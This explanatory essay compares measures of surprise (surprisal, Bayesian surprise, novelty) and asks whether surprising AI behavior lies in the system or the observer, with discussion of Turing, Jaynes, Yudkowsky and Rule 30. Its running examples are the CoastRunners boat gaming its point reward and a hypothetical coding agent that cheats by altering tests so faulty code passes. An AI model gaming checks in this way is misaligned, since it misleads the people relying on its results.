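# Whether surprising AI behavior is a fact about the system or about the observer

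## What surprise is and how it is measured

Surprising AI behavior is behavior that the people who build, test or use an artificial intelligence (AI) system did not expect. In a well-known case from 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a video game in which boats race around a course and earn points for hitting targets along the way. The researchers rewarded the program for points, assuming that a program that scored well would also race well. The boat instead circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets that kept reappearing. It rammed other boats, repeatedly caught fire and never finished the course, but it scored about 20% higher than human players did on average.

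One explanation attributes the surprise to the system, because training produces behavior that nobody specified in advance and some of it will be unpredictable, as the lagoon was. The other attributes it to the designers. The system collected points because they rewarded points, and anyone who had looked at the course and asked where points were easiest to collect might have found the lagoon in an afternoon. The difference matters in practice because developers can work on better prediction if poor prediction is the problem, but they need safeguards that don't depend on prediction if some systems remain unpredictable however good the methods are.

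A third position treats surprise as a relation between a system and a predictor with limited information and computing power. Testing any of these positions requires a precise definition of "surprise". *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 mathematical definitions from neuroscience and psychology, and which of two people an event surprised more can depend on the definition used.

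### What there is to predict

AI behavior is surprising only when it violates the expectations of an observer, who may be a designer, an evaluator, a user or a professional forecaster. The observer's predictive model consists of the probabilities they assign to what the system might do and the reasoning behind those probabilities. The observer may not have written this model down or even be conscious of it.

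Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a computer gives the network examples or tasks, measures the error or reward, and adjusts each weight slightly to improve the result. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers write the training procedure and choose the data, but no one writes the resulting behavior line by line.

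The weights start at random values, and the training examples arrive in random order. A number called the seed determines both. Two training runs that follow the same recipe with different seeds can produce different systems. The finished system often uses randomness too. A language model, which is a network trained to continue text, usually draws each next word from a list of probabilities, and a separate sampling seed determines those draws.

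Developers measure a finished system with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Before they train a large system, they can use a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts the system's average training error from its size and the amount of data and computation used to train it. A scaling law can predict average error accurately without predicting whether the system will be able to do a particular task or whether it will cheat on one.

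Forecasts about AI systems also have very different targets, and people arguing about predictability tend to switch between them. One target is a single output, such as whether an agent will cheat on a particular task in a particular run. Another is the general behavior of a finished system, such as the share of runs in which it cheats, which an observer can estimate by running the system a thousand times. The hardest target is the behavior of a system that nobody has built yet, because the observer can't run it and has to reason from earlier systems, scaling laws and the training plan. The boat-race designers formed their expectations at this stage. Success with one target does not carry over to another. For example, an evaluator can know a system's cheating rate to within a fraction of a percent and still not know whether it will cheat on the next run.

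### Novelty and surprisal

To compare the definitions, suppose a coding agent works through programming tasks step by step, and automatic tests check the result. The agent sometimes cheats by altering the tests so that faulty code passes. The developer has a log of 10,000 runs. The agent cheated in 800 of them, all among the 1,000 runs in which it had permission to edit the test files.

Novelty is difference from what has come before, whether or not anyone expected it. Modirshanechi, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Surprise and novelty in the brain*, start from the familiarity of an observation, which is roughly the share of past observations that were of the same kind:

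familiarity f(x) = (number of times x has occurred + constant) / (number of observations + constant)

novelty of x = −log₂ f(x)

The constants keep familiarity above zero. Cheating has a familiarity of about 8% in the log, so a cheat has a novelty of 3.64 bits. This figure is the same on every task because the formula doesn't include the circumstances.

Surprisal does depend on the circumstances. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to what happened, given whatever the observer knew beforehand:

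surprisal of x = −log₂ q(x | c)

Here q is the observer's probability and c is the information at hand, which psychologists call the cue. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the probability. According to a teaching page from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, correctly calling heads on one coin toss brings one bit of surprisal, three heads on three coins bring three bits, and winning a lottery brings about 24.

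Suppose an observer has the agent's log and adds one imaginary cheat and one imaginary honest run to each count so that no outcome has a probability of zero. On a task where the agent may edit the tests, the observer gives cheating a probability of 80%, so a cheat has a surprisal of 0.32 bits. On a task where it may not, the observer has seen 9,000 honest runs and no cheats, so a cheat has a surprisal of about 13 bits. The novelty is 3.64 bits in both cases.

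Modirshanechi and colleagues use sequences of shapes to distinguish novelty from surprise. A viewer watches a red square and a red circle alternate for a while. If a blue triangle then appears, it is both novel and surprising. If a red circle appears where the square should be, surprise is high but novelty is low, because the viewer has seen many red circles. If the sequence instead changes to alternating blue squares and blue triangles, the viewer expects the triangle by its second appearance but has hardly ever seen one, so surprise is low while novelty is still fairly high. Brains also seem to treat novelty and surprise differently. Their review describes neurons in the visual cortex of mice that respond strongly to new images but show no such response when a familiar image breaks a highly regular pattern.

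The difference between novelty and surprise matters for AI because almost any long paragraph from a language model is a string of words no one has seen before, yet hardly any of those paragraphs astonish their readers. A familiar behavior where it doesn't belong, such as cheating on a task with locked tests, can be far more alarming than a new one.

Surprisal depends on a forecast and an event, so it can be calculated from written records without asking how anybody felt. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* (Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues, 2016) reviews experiments in which a word's surprisal correlates with the time readers spend on it. But people can also fail to notice an event with high surprisal. The paper recalls the well-known experiment in which people counting passes in a basketball video fail to notice a person in a gorilla costume walking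 through. Few of those viewers would have given the gorilla a high probability in advance. An evaluator who looks only at a final benchmark score can miss a cheat in the same way, but missing it doesn't lower its surprisal.

### Bayesian surprise and the television static

The usual complaint against surprisal is that it can be high even when nobody learns anything. *Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dartboard on which every spot is equally likely to be hit. The probability of hitting any exact spot is tiny, so the surprisal is large wherever the dart lands. Yet a person who understands the board learns nothing from the result and would not call it surprising.

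Baldi (2002), in *A Computational Theory of Surprise*, proposed measuring surprise by what an observation does to the observer. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, developed the idea and tested it on people watching video. Their observer starts with a set of hypotheses about the world and a prior, meaning a probability P(h) for each hypothesis h. Data D arrive, and Bayes' theorem turns the prior into a posterior, the updated probabilities P(h | D):

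P(h | D) = P(D | h) P(h) / P(D)

Bayesian surprise is the distance between the two sets of beliefs:

Bayesian surprise = Σ P(h | D) log₂ [P(h | D) / P(h)]

The sum runs over all hypotheses and becomes an integral when they form a continuous range. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, which is an average of log ratios. It equals zero only when the data change no beliefs. Itti and Baldi named the unit the "wow". A hypothesis whose probability doubles contributes a log ratio of one wow.

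Television static is the standard illustration of the difference between surprisal and Bayesian surprise. If each pixel on a 640 by 480 screen is black or white with equal chance, every frame carries 307,200 bits of surprisal, because nothing in one frame helps to predict the next. Suppose a viewer gave a probability of one in a thousand to losing the signal. When the static appears, that probability jumps to nearly one, for a Bayesian surprise of about 10 bits. After that the viewer's beliefs barely change, so the Bayesian surprise of later frames is close to zero. Itti and Baldi used a similar example, a shower of randomly colored pixels, in the conference paper. In a journal article under the same title, Itti and Baldi (2009) held that only data which substantially change beliefs are surprising, however rare the data may be. They called static "in the long term the most boring of all television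 programs", a phrase Zarcone and colleagues quote when discussing what they call the snow-screen paradox.

Surprisal and Bayesian surprise can rank events in opposite orders. Zarcone and colleagues recount an argument about coincidences by the psychologists Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum, which can be illustrated with coin tosses. Suppose an observer thinks there is one chance in a thousand that a coin has two heads. If ten tosses produce an irregular mixture of heads and tails, that exact sequence has a surprisal of 10.0 bits and a Bayesian surprise of about 0.001 bits. If all ten come up heads, the surprisal is slightly lower, at 9.0 bits, because a two-headed coin would be certain to produce that sequence. But the Bayesian surprise is much higher, at about 4 bits, because the observer now thinks the coin is about as likely as not to have two heads.

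The evidence is mixed on whether Bayesian surprise or surprisal is closer to what people mean by surprise. Itti and Baldi recorded eight viewers' eyes over 25 minutes of video clips and analyzed 10,192 jumps of gaze. Some 72% of the jumps landed on places with more than average Bayesian surprise, and the figure was 84% where all four viewers of a clip had picked the same spot. Bayesian surprise predicted gaze nearly 20% better than the next best measure, which was based on visual outliers. However, they calculated it from the beliefs of 72 simulated detectors for color, motion and similar features, and did not measure what the viewers themselves believed. *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences*, by contrast, found that an approximate measure of surprisal predicted listeners' ratings of how unpredictable a sequence of sounds was, and that Bayesian surprise did much worse, although the two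 measures mostly rose and fell together within a sequence. Perhaps both results are right, since attracting a glance and earning a rating of "unpredictable" are different tasks.

### Two observers and one cheat

The difference between surprisal and Bayesian surprise is easiest to see when two people make the same forecast. Neither has access to the developer's log, and both think there is a 1% chance that the coding agent will cheat on its next run.

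The newcomer has little evidence, and their beliefs about the cheating rate follow a distribution written Beta(1, 99). A person with Beta(a, b) beliefs forecasts a rate of a/(a + b) and learns as if they had already seen a + b runs, with cheating in a of them. The veteran holds Beta(100, 9900), perhaps after watching 10,000 runs of the same developer's previous agent. The veteran is almost certain that the rate is between 0.8% and 1.2%, while the newcomer would not be amazed to find a rate of 2% or 3%.

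The agent cheats. Both observers incur −log₂ 0.01 = 6.64 bits of surprisal.

To find the Bayesian surprise, note that one cheat changes Beta(a, b) into Beta(a + 1, b). For whole numbers a and b, the divergence of posterior from prior then reduces to a simple expression:

Bayesian surprise = [ln((a + b)/a) − (1/(a + 1) + 1/(a + 2) + … + 1/(a + b))] / ln 2

For the newcomer, the sum from 1/2 to 1/100 is 4.187. Since ln 100 is 4.605, the difference is 0.418, and dividing by ln 2 gives 0.60 bits. For the veteran, the sum from 1/101 to 1/10,000 is 4.600, and the same calculation gives about 0.007 bits. The newcomer's forecast for the next run nearly doubles, to 1.98%, while the veteran's rises to 1.01%.

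There is an exact relation between the two measures. Bayes' theorem says that P(h | D)/P(h) equals P(D | h)/P(D). Taking logarithms and averaging over the posterior gives:

surprisal = Bayesian surprise + average of −log₂ P(D | h) over the updated beliefs

Of the newcomer's 6.64 bits, 0.60 come from learning, and the other 6.04 would remain even for someone who already held the updated view and knew the rate. Nearly all of the veteran's surprisal is of this second kind, as is nearly all the surprisal of a frame of static.

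The sources do not all measure the divergence in the same direction, so readers have to check which one each source uses. Itti and Baldi measure the divergence of the posterior from the prior, as above, and so do Wang and colleagues. Modirshanechi and colleagues measure the divergence of the prior from the posterior in their taxonomy. That makes the newcomer's Bayesian surprise 0.83 bits instead of 0.60, while the veteran's stays at about 0.007. The difference is often this harmless, but it can be drastic. A doubter might give even odds to "this agent never cheats" and "this agent cheats in 2% of runs". Like the newcomer and the veteran, the doubter forecasts a 1% chance of cheating and incurs 6.64 bits of surprisal when the agent cheats. One cheat rules out the first hypothesis, which is one bit of Bayesian surprise in Itti and Baldi's direction and an infinite amount in the other.

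The taxonomy by Modirshanechi and colleagues helps explain why the definitions give different results. It sorts them partly by how much information about the observer's beliefs they require. Some only compare the observer's best guess with the outcome. Surprisal requires the probability the observer assigned to the outcome, and Bayesian surprise requires the observer's entire distribution of beliefs. The taxonomy also sorts the definitions by what they measure: failed prediction, evidence that the environment has changed, failed prediction corrected for confidence, or information gained. The comparison below applies several of the definitions to the newcomer and the veteran.

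| Measure of the one cheat | Newcomer, Beta(1, 99) | Veteran, Beta(100, 9900) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error of the forecast | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Surprisal | 6.64 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Bayes factor surprise | 50 | 50 |
| Bayesian surprise, posterior from prior | 0.60 bits | 0.007 bits |
| Bayesian surprise, prior from posterior | 0.83 bits | 0.007 bits |
| Confidence-corrected surprise | 11.7 bits | 13.6 bits |

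The last row reverses the order. Confidence-corrected surprise compares the observer's current beliefs with those that a person with no prior opinion would form from this one event, and by that standard the veteran, who was surer, was more surprised. Both answers are reasonable, since the veteran was more committed to a low rate and the newcomer learned more. A dispute about who was "really" more surprised would be about what the word means. Brain recordings may not settle it either, because Modirshanechi and colleagues cite a study of touch in which prediction, information gain and confidence-corrected surprise each left its own trace in the brain's electrical activity.

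A more serious question is whether the veteran is right to be so little surprised by the cheat. Wang and colleagues object that Bayesian surprise fades as data accumulate, so an observer with a long history becomes too slow to change their beliefs. Their example is the J particle, whose unusually long lifetime would barely have changed the beliefs of physicists who averaged it in with everything they knew about the lifetimes of other particles. They are right that surprise fades, and in the example above a hundredfold increase in experience cut it by a factor of about 85. But the fault seems to lie more in the list of hypotheses than in the measure. A physicist who had given even a small probability to an unknown kind of particle would have changed their beliefs substantially.

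The veteran's list has the same gap. It contains many possible cheating rates and leaves out the possibility that the new agent differs from the old one. Bayes factor surprise addresses this. It is the probability of the event for an observer who starts afresh, divided by its probability under current beliefs. If starting afresh means giving a cheat even odds, the ratio is 0.50/0.01 = 50. Suppose the veteran had also allowed a 1% chance, on any run, that the agent has changed and the old record no longer applies. After one cheat the probability of a change would be

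(0.01 × 0.50) / (0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.34

After one unexpected cheat, the veteran would then think there was about a one in three chance that the old record was worthless. The even odds are a generous assumption, and lower odds would make the effect smaller. Still, developers do update AI systems without renaming them, and an observer who never allows for that will be stubborn in the way Wang and colleagues describe.

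### Splitting expected surprisal in two

Surprisal is more useful than other measures of surprise for separating the system's contribution from the observer's. A single event is not enough to do this, since even a perfect forecaster sees unlikely things happen. But average surprisal over many runs is the sum of a part that no forecaster with the same information could remove and a part due to errors in the observer's forecasts.

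Let p(x) be the true probability of each outcome and q(x) the observer's probability. The observer's expected surprisal is the average of −log₂ q(x), weighted by how often each outcome really occurs. Since −log₂ q(x) equals −log₂ p(x) plus log₂ [p(x)/q(x)], the average separates:

Σ p(x) [−log₂ q(x)] = Σ p(x) [−log₂ p(x)] + Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

The first sum on the right is the entropy, which is the expected surprisal of someone who knows the true probabilities. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, this time between the true probabilities and the observer's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the observer has the probabilities exactly right. (A finer split gives a separate term to the limits on a predictor's computation.)

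The developer's log puts the agent's cheating rate at 8%, and the observer says 1%. A cheat brings 6.64 bits and an honest run 0.0145 bits, so the expected surprisal is

0.08 × 6.64 + 0.92 × 0.0145 = 0.545 bits per run

A person who knew the 8% rate would have 3.64 bits of surprise at a cheat and 0.120 bits at an honest run. The average, weighted by how often each occurs, is the entropy, 0.402 bits. The remaining 0.143 bits, about a quarter of the total, come from the observer's error.

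That error is not spread evenly across runs. The observer who says 1% does better than the perfectly informed one by 0.106 bits on honest runs, but worse by exactly 3 bits on cheats, because 8% is 1% doubled three times. Weighted by frequency, the loss is 0.240 bits and the gain is 0.097. An overconfident forecaster therefore does slightly better most of the time and much worse on rare occasions, which is one reason a short trial can make a bad predictive model look good. A forecaster who gives cheating no chance at all looks even better until the first cheat, when the surprisal is infinite.

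The split also shows why frequent surprise does not prove that anyone is mistaken. If the agent cheated in half of its runs, an observer who knew this would still have one bit of surprise on every run, and could not reduce it. If it cheated every time, its behavior would have no entropy, and any surprise would come from the observer's inaccurate expectations.

Bayesian surprise becomes relevant again when the observers can learn. If the newcomer and the veteran both watch 100 runs, 8 of which are cheats, the newcomer's forecast rises from 1% to 4.5%, and the error falls from 0.143 to 0.017 bits per run. The veteran's forecast rises only to 1.07%, and the error is still 0.136 bits per run. In this case, experience with the older agent left the veteran with a worse forecast than the newcomer, who had no experience. The two began with the same forecast and expected surprisal, but they differed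 in how much the same evidence would change their forecasts, which a single probability doesn't show.

The calculations so far assume that 8% is the true probability that the agent cheats. That figure came from a log, and in the same log every cheat happened on a task where the agent could edit the tests. Someone who knows which tasks allow this can predict an 80% chance of cheating on those tasks, which are one in ten, and 0% on the rest. The entropy is then only 0.072 bits per run. Under these probabilities, the observer who always says 1% still has an expected surprisal of 0.545 bits, but 0.473 bits of it now count as error. Because the agent is a computer program, someone with its weights, the task, the sampling seed and a machine that executes the program in exactly the same way can run it first and see whether it cheats. The true probability for each run is then either 0 or 1, the entropy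 is zero, and all 0.545 bits are the error of the observer who says 1%.

The observer's share of the surprise went from about a quarter to the whole across these three calculations, although neither the agent nor the observer's forecast changed. Itti and Baldi list three sources of the uncertainty that surprise requires: real randomness, missing information and limited computing resources. A program with all its seeds fixed has no real randomness. Either its true probabilities are all 0 and 1, so every surprise it causes belongs to the observer, or "true" has to mean true given some stated information. The second option requires choosing that information and justifying the choice.

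## The view that surprise belongs to the observer

The view that surprise belongs to the observer goes back to an argument about whether a computer can do anything new. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She warned readers not to exaggerate its powers. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

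Lovelace's notes suggest that the engine would have surprised people, and she did not claim otherwise. She pointed out that it could solve a formula nobody had worked out, as long as somebody knew the steps. She also mentioned that astronomers calculating the Moon's motion agreed exactly on only 101 of about 295 coefficients. Any values a working engine produced for the rest would have contradicted at least one astronomer.

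Alan Turing (1950) answered a variant of Ada Lovelace's remark, that a machine can never "take us by surprise". He replied that machines surprised him very often, because he either did too few calculations to know what to expect or did them in "a hurried, slipshod fashion, taking risks". For example, he might assume that the voltage at one point was the same as at another, forget the assumption by the end of the experiment, and be surprised by the result.

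Turing thought that people who deny machines can surprise anyone wrongly assume that a person who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. Someone can know every rule in a program and still not know what it will do, because working that out takes time. Turing therefore defends the surprises as real but attributes them to the person who is surprised.

Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, objects that Turing replaced the question of originality with one about surprise, though either often occurs without the other. An unrecognized artist can be original without surprising anyone, and a person can astonish an audience while following instructions exactly. She also quotes a 1951 broadcast in which Turing said that if a program did something interesting that its programmers had not anticipated, he would be inclined to credit the machine with originating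 it. By that test, whether a given result counts as original could depend on how careful the programmer was. Delacroix notes that a mother may be unable to anticipate her toddler's everyday behavior without thinking the toddler original.

### The mind projection fallacy

In *Clearing Up Mysteries*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes (1989) named the error of treating one's own thoughts or uncertainty as a property of things the "mind projection fallacy". He compared it to a film projector, which makes marks on a tiny strip of film look like real objects moving across a large screen. People commit the fallacy when they take something they have imagined for a feature of nature, or when they don't know what will happen and conclude that the outcome is undetermined.

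For Jaynes, a probability describes somebody's information about the world, while a frequency is a measurable fact about the world. His example in *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990) uses events that seem to arrive at random at a steady average rate, such as clicks from a detector. The number of clicks in a given time follows the Poisson distribution. But a programmer could write a hundred different programs in which the earlier clicks completely determine the time of the next one, and all of them could fit that distribution without showing any correlation. An experimenter who didn't know the rule would have almost no chance of finding it by collecting more clicks, and might announce that there was no rule.

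Turing had already written a program of this kind for the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-digit number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict from its replies how it would answer a number they hadn't tried. He argued that no amount of searching can establish that a system follows no laws.

AI textbooks can invite the same error. Russell and Norvig write in their textbook that the function a program has to learn is sometimes "stochastic", meaning that the input does not determine the output. Weinman's *Bayesian Learning (cont.)*, a page of course exercises, asks students to write them a letter as Jaynes, explaining why this could be a mind projection fallacy. A student might point to the coding agent, whose cheating looks much more random when the input leaves out whether it may edit the tests.

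### Two observers of one event

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays on reasoning appear on the website Read the Sequences, extended the fallacy beyond probability. *Mind Projection Fallacy* (2008) discusses old science-fiction magazine covers that show alien monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, so they never asked whether a creature with a different evolutionary history would notice it. *Think Like Reality* (2007) applies the idea to surprise: "Surprise exists in the map, not in the territory". The map is a person's beliefs, and the territory is the world. Quantum physics worked the same way for billions of years before anyone found it weird, and he argues that people find it weird because they expect the world to consist of little billiard balls.

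The argument behind this runs as follows:

1. Two observers can watch the same event and differ in how much it surprises them.
2. The event, and the system that produced it, are the same for both.
3. Something that is the same for both cannot explain a difference between them.
4. The difference therefore lies in the observers: in what they knew, what they assumed or how much they calculated.

Turing's number program is a clear example. An outsider who thinks all sixteen-digit replies are equally likely has about 53 bits of surprisal at each new reply, while Turing has none if he has the program and enough time to work through it.

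Yudkowsky's own everyday example is weaker. In *Chaotic Inversion* he recalls telling friends that when he couldn't work he watched only short videos, because he might become able to work again at any moment. They suggested a whole movie. It struck him that other people could apparently predict when they would be able to work, and that "maybe" his own working day wasn't chaotic and he was just bad at predicting it. But his friends were predicting their own days, so the example compares different observers watching different systems, and his days may really have been more erratic than theirs.

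Even with a clean example, the four steps prove less than the view needs. They explain why two observers differ, but not why either is as surprised as they are. If two students get different marks on the same exam, the difference lies in the students, but that doesn't show that exams have no difficulty. The same argument can be applied to one observer and two agents. Suppose the observer studies both agents equally carefully, and one cheats in half its runs while the other never cheats. The observer will remain uncertain about the first agent but not the second. Since the observer is the same, the reasoning of step 3 implies that the difference lies in the agents.

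A defender of this view can answer that a better-informed observer would predict the first agent's behavior too. This is true of a program with fixed seeds, since someone could run an identical copy first. The view therefore also has to assume that, for every surprise, some possible observer would have predicted it. It is harder to say how much this assumption supports the view when no actual observer comes close.

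### What the view asks of designers

A designer who accepts this view should treat each surprise as evidence against their own predictive model. Yudkowsky's rule is to discard a model if events that were very unlikely under it keep happening. Repetition matters because unlikely events sometimes happen even when the model is right. *Seeing Patterns in Randomness* (Maguire, Moser and colleagues, 2018) similarly argues that surprising observations are not only improbable but also undermine the observer's model and suggest a different cause.

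A single surprise can still change a designer's beliefs a lot if the designer has a rival model to compare. Suppose a designer expects the agent to cheat in 1% of runs but allows a 10% chance that the rate is 8%. A cheat is eight times as likely under the higher rate, so after one cheat the designer should raise the probability of the higher rate from 10% to 47%. It would take about 28 honest runs in a row to bring it back to 10%.

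Sometimes a surprising report is wrong and the observer's model is fine. In *Your Strength as a Rationalist*, Yudkowsky describes a stranger in a chat room who said that a friend had called an ambulance for chest pains, and that the paramedics had told the friend it was nothing and left. Yudkowsky believed that ambulance crews took practically everyone to hospital. He explained the discrepancy away by assuming that the paramedics knew best, but the friend had made the story up. A designer who hears that an agent cheated on a task with locked tests should likewise check that the tests were locked.

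Yudkowsky also concluded that someone who can explain every outcome equally well knows nothing. If a designer explains afterwards why the agent was bound to cheat, but could have explained just as fluently why it was bound to be honest, the explanation is worthless. Turing's voltage example suggests writing the assumptions down before the run as a simple precaution. In the boat-race case, it would have been enough to write "a program that scores well will also race well".

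The view also rules out "it's emergent" as an explanation. In *The Futility of Emergence*, Yudkowsky attacks the broad sense of the word, in which high-level behavior arises from the interaction of many simple parts. He argues that this description fits everything larger than a quark, and that calling intelligence emergent adds no new predictions. He accepts "emerges from" when a specific model follows. By this standard, "the cheating is emergent" explains nothing, but "the cheating emerges from a reward for passing tests, together with permission to edit them" is an explanation, because it predicts that the cheating will stop when the developer locks the tests.

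A commenter on *Is Emergence Magic?* accuses Yudkowsky of attacking weak versions of emergence and ignoring its leading philosophers. The commenter recalls that when someone offered superconductivity as a perfect example of emergence, Yudkowsky agreed and added that non-superconductivity was one too. *Emergence Spirals*, a 2025 blog post, defends the term even for patterns that reduce to known mechanisms, and denies that everything is emergent. AI researchers use a narrower definition, which helps because it allows a claim of emergence to be false. They call an ability emergent if larger systems have it and smaller ones lack it. But a designer can't use the label to predict which ability will appear next, or when.

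### When every competent observer is surprised

The two-observer argument works only if observers differ, and some systems may surprise everyone. Yampolskiy (2019) argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system more intelligent than humans. If every competent observer fails in the same way, it is natural to look for the reason in the system.

Defenders of the observer view reply that people can share the same ignorance. Every experimenter who studied Jaynes's clicks might wrongly agree that they were random. *Honesty in Inference*, an article in American Scientist, suggests why such agreement is so persuasive. Whether a coin lands heads depends on microscopic details. The details that lead to heads may differ between a new moon and a full moon, but the share of possible details that lead to heads hardly changes. Gamblers with quite different information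 therefore arrive at the same odds, which are easy to mistake for a property of the coin.

Observers may also share ignorance of a system's specific actions but not of the outcome. Yudkowsky notes that he can predict that the chess champion Garry Kasparov will win a game without being able to predict his moves, because he knows what Kasparov is trying to do. This narrows Yampolskiy's claim but doesn't refute it, because the claim is about specific actions. A weaker player can't reliably predict Kasparov's moves just by being more careful, since anyone who could do so would play as well as Kasparov.

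The reply shows that universal surprise doesn't prove the source is in the system. But a defender can use it in every case, however long and hard people have tried to predict the system, and Yudkowsky himself warns against explanations that fit any outcome. The reply is informative only when the defender can name the missing information, such as the rule in the case of the clicks or the permission to edit tests in the case of the coding agent. For a large neural network, the defender can point to the weights, but the developers already have those and may still not know what behavior follows from them. Turing foresaw this situation when he wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it.

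Quantum physics may be an exception. *'QBists' tackle quantum problems by adding a subjective aspect to science*, in Science News, explains that physicists generally treat the probability that a radioactive atom will decay today as an objective fact about nature. The QBists disagree, and so did Jaynes, who argued that an experiment could show only that nobody had found a cause for an event, not that it had none. If the majority is right, no observer could have foreseen the decay, and the extra premise is false. This matters little for most AI systems, which usually get their random numbers from deterministic programs much like the ones Jaynes described.

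### Error and negligence

The view can also seem to make every surprise the designer's fault. Yudkowsky's wording encourages this reading when he writes that if a strange fact turns out to be true, "the problem isn't the fact—it's you". Jaynes was gentler, holding that a wrong prediction is nothing to be upset about because it is how people discover influences they didn't know of. He compared rejecting a method of calculation because it gave a wrong prediction to disconnecting a fire alarm because the bell keeps ringing.

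A forecaster is mistaken if the forecast is wrong, and negligent if they took less care than the stakes and the effort of checking warranted. Turing admitted to some of both. Doing too few calculations may not be a fault, since nobody can do them all, but rushing one and forgetting the assumptions behind it is careless.

An observer's surprisal doesn't show whether the observer was negligent. In the case of the coding agent, one developer has no log and forecasts a 1% chance of cheating on the basis of earlier agents. A colleague makes the same forecast but has the log of 10,000 runs and hasn't opened it. When the agent cheats, both have the same surprisal, but only the colleague was negligent. Someone who has the log and guesses 8% without opening it is just as careless as the colleague, but has a lower surprisal by luck.

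The boat-race researchers were mistaken, but it is hard to call them negligent, because running the program in a video game was a safe and reasonable way to test their assumption. Hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable past events were, also makes people who already know about the lagoon poor judges of how easy the result was to foresee. It would be easier to call the researchers negligent if they had left the same assumption untested in the software of a real ferry.

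This reply separates surprise from blame, but neither it nor the rest of the observer view provides a standard for how much checking is enough. The colleague who left the log unopened was negligent because the log existed and would have taken a few minutes to read. Those are facts about what a forecaster in that position could have done, and measuring the colleague's surprise would not reveal them.

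## The view that some systems are surprising in themselves

The observer view is hardest to defend when the observer already has all the information. Developers, for example, can have every weight of a neural network and still be surprised by its behavior. If working out the consequences of known facts is hard enough, the difficulty starts to look like a feature of the system.

Some arguments for this view rest on proofs that no method can perform a certain task. Others show only that a prediction takes a lot of work, which is a much weaker claim but is easily mistaken for a claim that prediction is impossible.

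### Behavior with no shortcut

The simplest examples are cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that change color step by step according to a fixed rule. In the most basic kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and its next color depends only on its own color and those of its two neighbors. Three cells have eight possible color combinations, and a rule assigns a next color to each combination, so there are 256 possible rules.

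Rule 22 makes a cell black if exactly one of the three cells was black. Rule 30 differs from it in a single answer. When the left cell is white and the other two are black, Rule 22 gives white and Rule 30 gives black. Starting from one black cell, with 1 for black and 0 for white, they produce these rows:

| Row | Rule 22 | Black cells | Rule 30 | Black cells |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
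| 1 | 111 | 3 | 111 | 3 |
| 2 | 10001 | 2 | 11001 | 3 |
| 3 | 1110111 | 6 | 1101111 | 6 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 2 | 110010001 | 4 |
| 5 | 11100000111 | 6 | 11011110111 | 9 |
| 6 | 1000100010001 | 4 | 1100100001001 | 5 |
| 7 | 111011101110111 | 12 | 110111100111111 | 12 |

*Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that Rule 22 has a shortcut, a formula for the number of black cells in any row. If half the row number, rounded down, has k ones in binary, the row has 2ᵏ black cells, or three times as many if the row number is odd. For row one million, half is 500,000, which has seven ones in binary, so the row has 2⁷ = 128 black cells. Getting the same answer by filling in the rows one at a time would take about a trillion cell updates.

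Nobody knows a comparable formula for Rule 30. Its middle column starts 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and never seems to settle into a repeating pattern. According to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a website about the problem, the column passes the standard tests of randomness, and the software Mathematica used the rule for years to generate random integers. As far as anyone knows, an observer who doesn't run the rule can do no better than give each distant cell even odds, so each cell carries one bit of surprisal for that observer and none for an observer who runs the rule.

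The physicist Stephen Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, calls such behavior computationally irreducible. Even an observer who knows an irreducible system's rule and starting conditions perfectly must go through almost as many steps of computation as the system does to find out what it will do. In chaos, by contrast, forecasts fail because nobody knows the starting conditions exactly.

Wolfram's main argument concerns universal systems, which can imitate any computer given the right starting pattern. Suppose some predictor could always work out what a universal system will do in fewer steps than the system itself takes. The universal system could imitate that predictor, so the predictor would have to be faster than itself. This is suggestive, but imitation takes extra steps. The philosopher Hamed Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) also objects in *Setting the Demons Loose* that Wolfram never makes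 "as many steps" precise or proves the claim formally.

Even Rule 30 might have a shortcut. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered money for answers to basic questions about the middle column, including whether it ever starts repeating. It doesn't in the first billion steps. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) proves that the column never settles on a single color, but leaves open whether it settles into a longer repeating pattern. Another prize question is whether there is a quicker way to compute a distant cell. Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata*, proved limits on how complicated the rule's diagonals can be, but did not prove that computing a cell takes any minimum amount of work.

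### Weak emergence

The philosopher Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) defines emergence using the same idea. A large-scale feature of a system is weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the small-scale rules and the outside conditions, but only by simulating the system. The rules still produce everything that happens at the large scale.

His main example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a grid. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. A five-cell pattern called the R pentomino grows wildly under these rules and throws off "gliders", small shapes that travel across the grid. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows forever is to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps.

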